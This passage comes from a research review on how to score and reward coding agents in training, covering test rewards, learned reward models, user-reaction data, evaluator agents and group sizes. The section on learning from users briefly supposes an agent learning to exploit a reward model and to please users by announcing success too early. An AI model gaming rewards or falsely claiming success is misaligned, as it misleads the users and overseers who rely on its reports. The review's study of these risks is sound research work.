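The researchers tested the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. The combined reward reached 54.8%, against 51.8% for tests alone. With the reward model alone, the agent improved quickly at first but finished less strongly, which the researchers attribute to errors in the scores. With tests alone, it improved slowly and levelled off early, for which they blame the all-or-nothing reward and faulty tests. They also ran the trained agents on four other benchmarks:

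| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The reward model and the tests gave nearly equal results when used alone. The agent still ran its own code in real containers during every attempt, and the reward model replaced only the final scoring, so this result doesn't mean that the agent could have trained without execution.

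### How much weight the three points can bear

A 3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of 15 tasks. If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.2 points. It should be somewhat smaller here, because both agents attempted the same tasks. The combined reward also led on the other four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, but those scores come from the same trained agents. They show that the lead carries over to other tasks, but not that a second training run would reproduce it. All the runs used the same base model.

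The reward model may not explain the whole difference either. The combined reward subtracts half a point from unfinished attempts, whereas the paper describes the test-based signal as 0 or 1, so learning to finish on time could explain part of the gap. The combined reward also takes more compute per attempt, because it needs both the test run and a server for the reward model. With equal compute, the test-only agent would get more updates, though its early plateau suggests that they wouldn't help much.

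All the final scores come from benchmark tests, which could bias the comparison against the reward model. The reward model might teach the agent to write more general patches, such as ones that fix `kernS` for every input instead of only the string in the bug report. If the tests accept both kinds of patch, the scores wouldn't reflect that improvement. They also wouldn't reflect bad habits in patches that pass. Having experienced developers review the patches blind would help with both problems.

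The loss with the weaker reward model is much larger than the gain from the good one. The agent trained with the weaker model trailed the test-only agent by 8 to 15 points on the four extra benchmarks. The researchers call this reward model poorly calibrated, but it also learned from 5,000 trajectories instead of about 100,000, all of them another model's attempts at tasks from one collection, so the experiment can't show that calibration caused the loss. The researchers say the weaker model was about as good as SWE-RM at selecting attempts, so a developer who chooses a reward model by that ability alone risks training a much worse agent.

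Combined verifiers for mathematics bring gains of similar size. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small model that rechecks only the answers rejected by a rule added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another hybrid of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. These systems mostly recover correct answers written in unexpected formats. This differs from ranking failed patches, but the results still make a gain of about three points more plausible.

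### Choosing among finished attempts

In 2025, R2E-Gym and its successor DeepSWE combined tests and reward models for best-of-N selection. *SWE-RM* credits both with showing that the combination selects better than tests or reward models alone. A model writes the tests, so they are available for a new bug. The reward model can break ties between patches that pass the same number of tests, and the tests can catch a patch that reads well but crashes.

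DeepSWE's tests and reward model also allow a fairly close comparison between execution and learned scores. When each chose among 32 attempts by the two Qwen agents, the tests did slightly better. *SWE-RM* reports that DeepSWE's reward model led by 0.4 points on a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B. The paper's own reward model, also called SWE-RM, beat both by at least 4 points on all three agents, so the quality of the reward model mattered more than the choice between running tests and using learned scores.

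The comparison left out DeepSWE's combined verifier, so it doesn't show whether model-written tests would add anything to a strong reward model. If they do, using them to adjust scores may work better than using them to reject attempts. Gupta and Joshi report a maths study in which only 25–39% of the answers accepted by a tool-based verifier were correct. Using this verifier to adjust each answer's weight in a vote improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected did harm.

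### Learning from users' reactions

A user who reported the `kernS` crash might reply to a special-case patch, "That only fixes my example," even if the patch passes hidden tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used such reactions as training data.

The conversations came from senior software engineers at the company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A Qwen-Plus model labelled each user's reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous response. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether criticism was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. This produced 535,737 labelled rounds from 125,528 trajectories.

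Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request. Code that didn't work and misunderstood requests accounted for 77.7% of the complaints.

The team compared three ways to train on this data. The first imitated every response equally. The second gave approved responses a weight of 1.2 and rejected ones 0.8. The third, Span-KTO, can also push the model away from a rejected response. It starts from a measure of how much more likely training has made a response *S*:

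$$R(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, *x* is the conversation so far and $y_t$ is one token of the response. The loss compares *R* with *z*, a running average over recent responses:

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta(R(S)-z)) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma(-\beta(R(S)-z)) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

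The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the weight of each kind of response, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. Minimising the loss makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because the S-shaped function $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, responses far from the average have less effect on training. The model learns neutral responses by imitation.

Span-KTO raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%, and raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 7.8 points. On Aone-bench, an internal software benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions in coding projects, it rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, but simple reweighting reached 67.0%. In failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a judge agent rated the Span-KTO model 34.5% better on efficiency and 26.5% better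 on communication.

The paper's introduction calls all five benchmarks internal, although three are public versions of SWE-bench. The largest gain is on Aone-bench, and it is the hardest to check because outsiders can't run that benchmark. Aone-bench's tasks may also resemble the work of the engineers whose reactions were used to train the model.

Rejected responses contained a lot of useful material. A response can contain thirty sensible steps and one bad edit, and the user's complaint doesn't identify the bad step. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% across the three SWE-bench sets. Ignoring the rejected responses lowered this to 37.2%, while giving them a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. But a weight of 0.5 scored only 35.1%, lower than ignoring them, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

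The experiment compares different uses of the same conversations. It doesn't include an agent trained on test results from the same starting point, so it can't show whether user reactions or test results improve agents more. It does show that users' reactions contain information that helps an agent pass tests it never trained on. The team chose not to train a reward model on the reactions because it expected a stronger policy to exploit such a model. Since the labels were fixed and came from old conversations, the agent had no chance to learn tricks that please users, such as announcing success too early. It could learn them if it were trained on live reactions, which the team suggests as a next step.

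### Evaluating whole software projects

Tests are especially scarce when an agent writes a complete program from a specification, because different designs need different tests. For such projects, fine-tuning on attempts that the evaluator agent in *The Verification Horizon* approved led to a final score only 1.91 points higher than fine-tuning on random ones. The results during training make even that gap look less secure:

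| Fine-tuning data | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,139 random attempts | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| 9,139 approved attempts | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All 19,050 attempts | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The two smaller sets ran out at step 426, so their third figure comes from that step. The model trained on all the attempts lost 2 points between two checkpoints and then gained 3.6, even though each figure is an average of three test runs. A gap of 1.91 between two models could therefore depend on when training stopped. The evaluator was also the same model that wrote the programs, so it may have overlooked the same problems it missed when writing them.

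The team also compared four models in the role of evaluator on 104 specifications, with up to four programs for each. The original projects' test suites supplied the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evaluator | How often it chose the best program | Average test score of the programs it approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.595 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.610 |
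| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.611 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst evaluator at choosing the best program, but the programs it approved were about as good on average as those the other evaluators approved. With 118 to 139 approved programs per evaluator, the averages are too close to rank the evaluators as filters. Still, evaluators whose selection accuracy differed by up to 16 points filtered almost equally well. A filter mainly has to keep out bad attempts and can lose some good ones. The team argues that an evaluator used for reinforcement learning has to rank attempts consistently and spread out its scores, since an agent learns nothing from uniformly low scores. The team reports no reinforcement learning with this evaluator that would test this claim.

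### Is one reward at the end enough?

A reward model or partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that agents on long tasks can do without such denser signals if they make enough attempts. Its argument begins with the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both a pass and a failure:

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Here *p* is the agent's success rate on the task. If the agent solves a task one time in twenty, only 34% of groups of eight give any signal, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Earlier teams working on AppWorld used groups of at most eight, found that the hardest tasks hurt training, and either dropped those tasks or added denser rewards. The paper attributes the harm to the small groups rather than to the tasks.

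A developer can estimate the necessary group size *n* from the success rate *p* in a trial run. To get a signal from a share $\tau$ of groups on a hard task, *n* has to be at least about $\ln(1-\tau)/\ln(1-p)$. For example, a success rate of 5% and a target share of 80% require a group size of about 32.

AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so the agent sees each one many times, and its behaviour can become so uniform that it stops exploring. The researchers counter this by adding a small KL penalty and using each batch of attempts for only one update.

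They trained Qwen3-14B with 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks in every one of 90 steps. Its success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. They then repeated the training with one change at a time:

| Change | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of attempts | 17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 16.4 |
| No KL penalty | 7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest tier | 6.0 |
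| Equal weight for every attempt, whatever its length | 5.4 |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 1.8 |

Partial credit made little difference with groups of 32. It lowered the score by 1.8 points, or about three of the 168 test tasks, in a single training run, which is weak evidence that it does harm. The experiment did not test partial credit with groups of eight, where dense rewards should help most because most groups on hard tasks contain only failures. The agent trained with groups of eight also made only a quarter as many attempts in total, so its 16.4-point loss combines the effects of smaller groups and less training data.

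The argument for denser rewards is also good, because they can rank failed attempts. If an AppWorld task has ten checks and every attempt fails, partial credit still gives an attempt that passed six a higher reward than one that passed two. The danger is that the higher-scoring attempt took an approach that could never pass the other four. A study of training recipes, which *Explore More, Drift Less* cites as an opposing view, concluded that small models need rewards in stages.

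In *SWE-RM*, the agent trained only on test results levelled off early, and the reward model's score helped. These results seem to contradict the case for a single reward at the end. However, the test-only agent used groups of 16, in which a task with a 5% success rate gives a signal only 56% of the time. The reward model may have helped mainly by providing a signal in the other groups. If so, it should help less with groups of 32, which neither paper tested.

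The choice then depends partly on time and compute. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the time in containers, while a reward model only scores existing attempts. Yao and colleagues found that scoring the first 40 steps worked slightly better than test rewards on complete attempts, with about half the tokens. For an agent whose attempts take hours, a dense score may be worth some loss of accuracy. When attempts take little time and compute, running more of them with test rewards avoids giving the agent a reward model to exploit.

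The researchers also applied their method to software repair. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified after training on repositories that don't appear in the benchmark. This time they used groups of 16 attempts and gave a reward of −0.2 to those that produced no usable patch, so the feedback was slightly more informative than pass or fail. They didn't train a second agent with denser rewards for comparison.

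All the rewards in both domains came from running tests, so the argument is about how much detail an agent needs in its feedback. It doesn't show whether that feedback should come from execution or from a model.

### A survey that found no agent training studies

Besides the four-reward comparison, Cui and colleagues trained a desktop agent with several different judges, and the Qwen Team trained web-page builders with static and interactive ones. Chen and colleagues compared simulated environments with real ones. Taken literally, then, Gupta and Joshi go too far when they conclude that "training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist" and that the evidence on agents comes from audits. They searched for research on errors in automatic rewards using keywords and the references of four starting papers, and they warn that they may have missed work framed in other terms. Much of the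 work on agents is framed as a new training method and reports verifier errors only in passing.

The statement holds in a narrower sense, because none of these agent studies planted a known error in a verifier and measured how the error spread, as Egashira and colleagues did with sums. The verifiers in the agent studies differ in several ways at once, so the results show which verifier worked better but rarely why.

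Developers don't have a good estimate of how accurate an agent's verifier has to be. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of short-answer tasks in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, training stalled at a reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The first result doesn't transfer directly to agents, because Sun and colleagues' agent improved by 3 points even though SWE-World's simulated verifier was right only about 75% of the time.

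### The evidence by use

| Use | Best-supported choice | Main evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting one of several attempts | Reliable tests if they exist. For a new bug, a reward model trained on many varied attempts, perhaps with model-written tests | *SWE-RM* gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on two agents. R2E-Gym and DeepSWE gained from combining tests with a reward model | Whether model-written tests improve on a strong reward model |
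| Filtering training data | Tests where they exist, otherwise an evaluator that approves few bad attempts | Approved attempts beat random ones by 1.9 points in *The Verification Horizon*. Simulated and real trajectories worked about equally well for Sun and colleagues | Whether filtering beats simply using more data |
| Rewarding an agent in training | Test results, with a well-trained reward model to separate attempts that have the same result | 54.8% against 51.8% for tests alone in *SWE-RM*, and losses of 8 to 15 points with a weaker reward model | Whether the gain survives repeated runs, larger groups and a final test that doesn't rely on benchmark tests |
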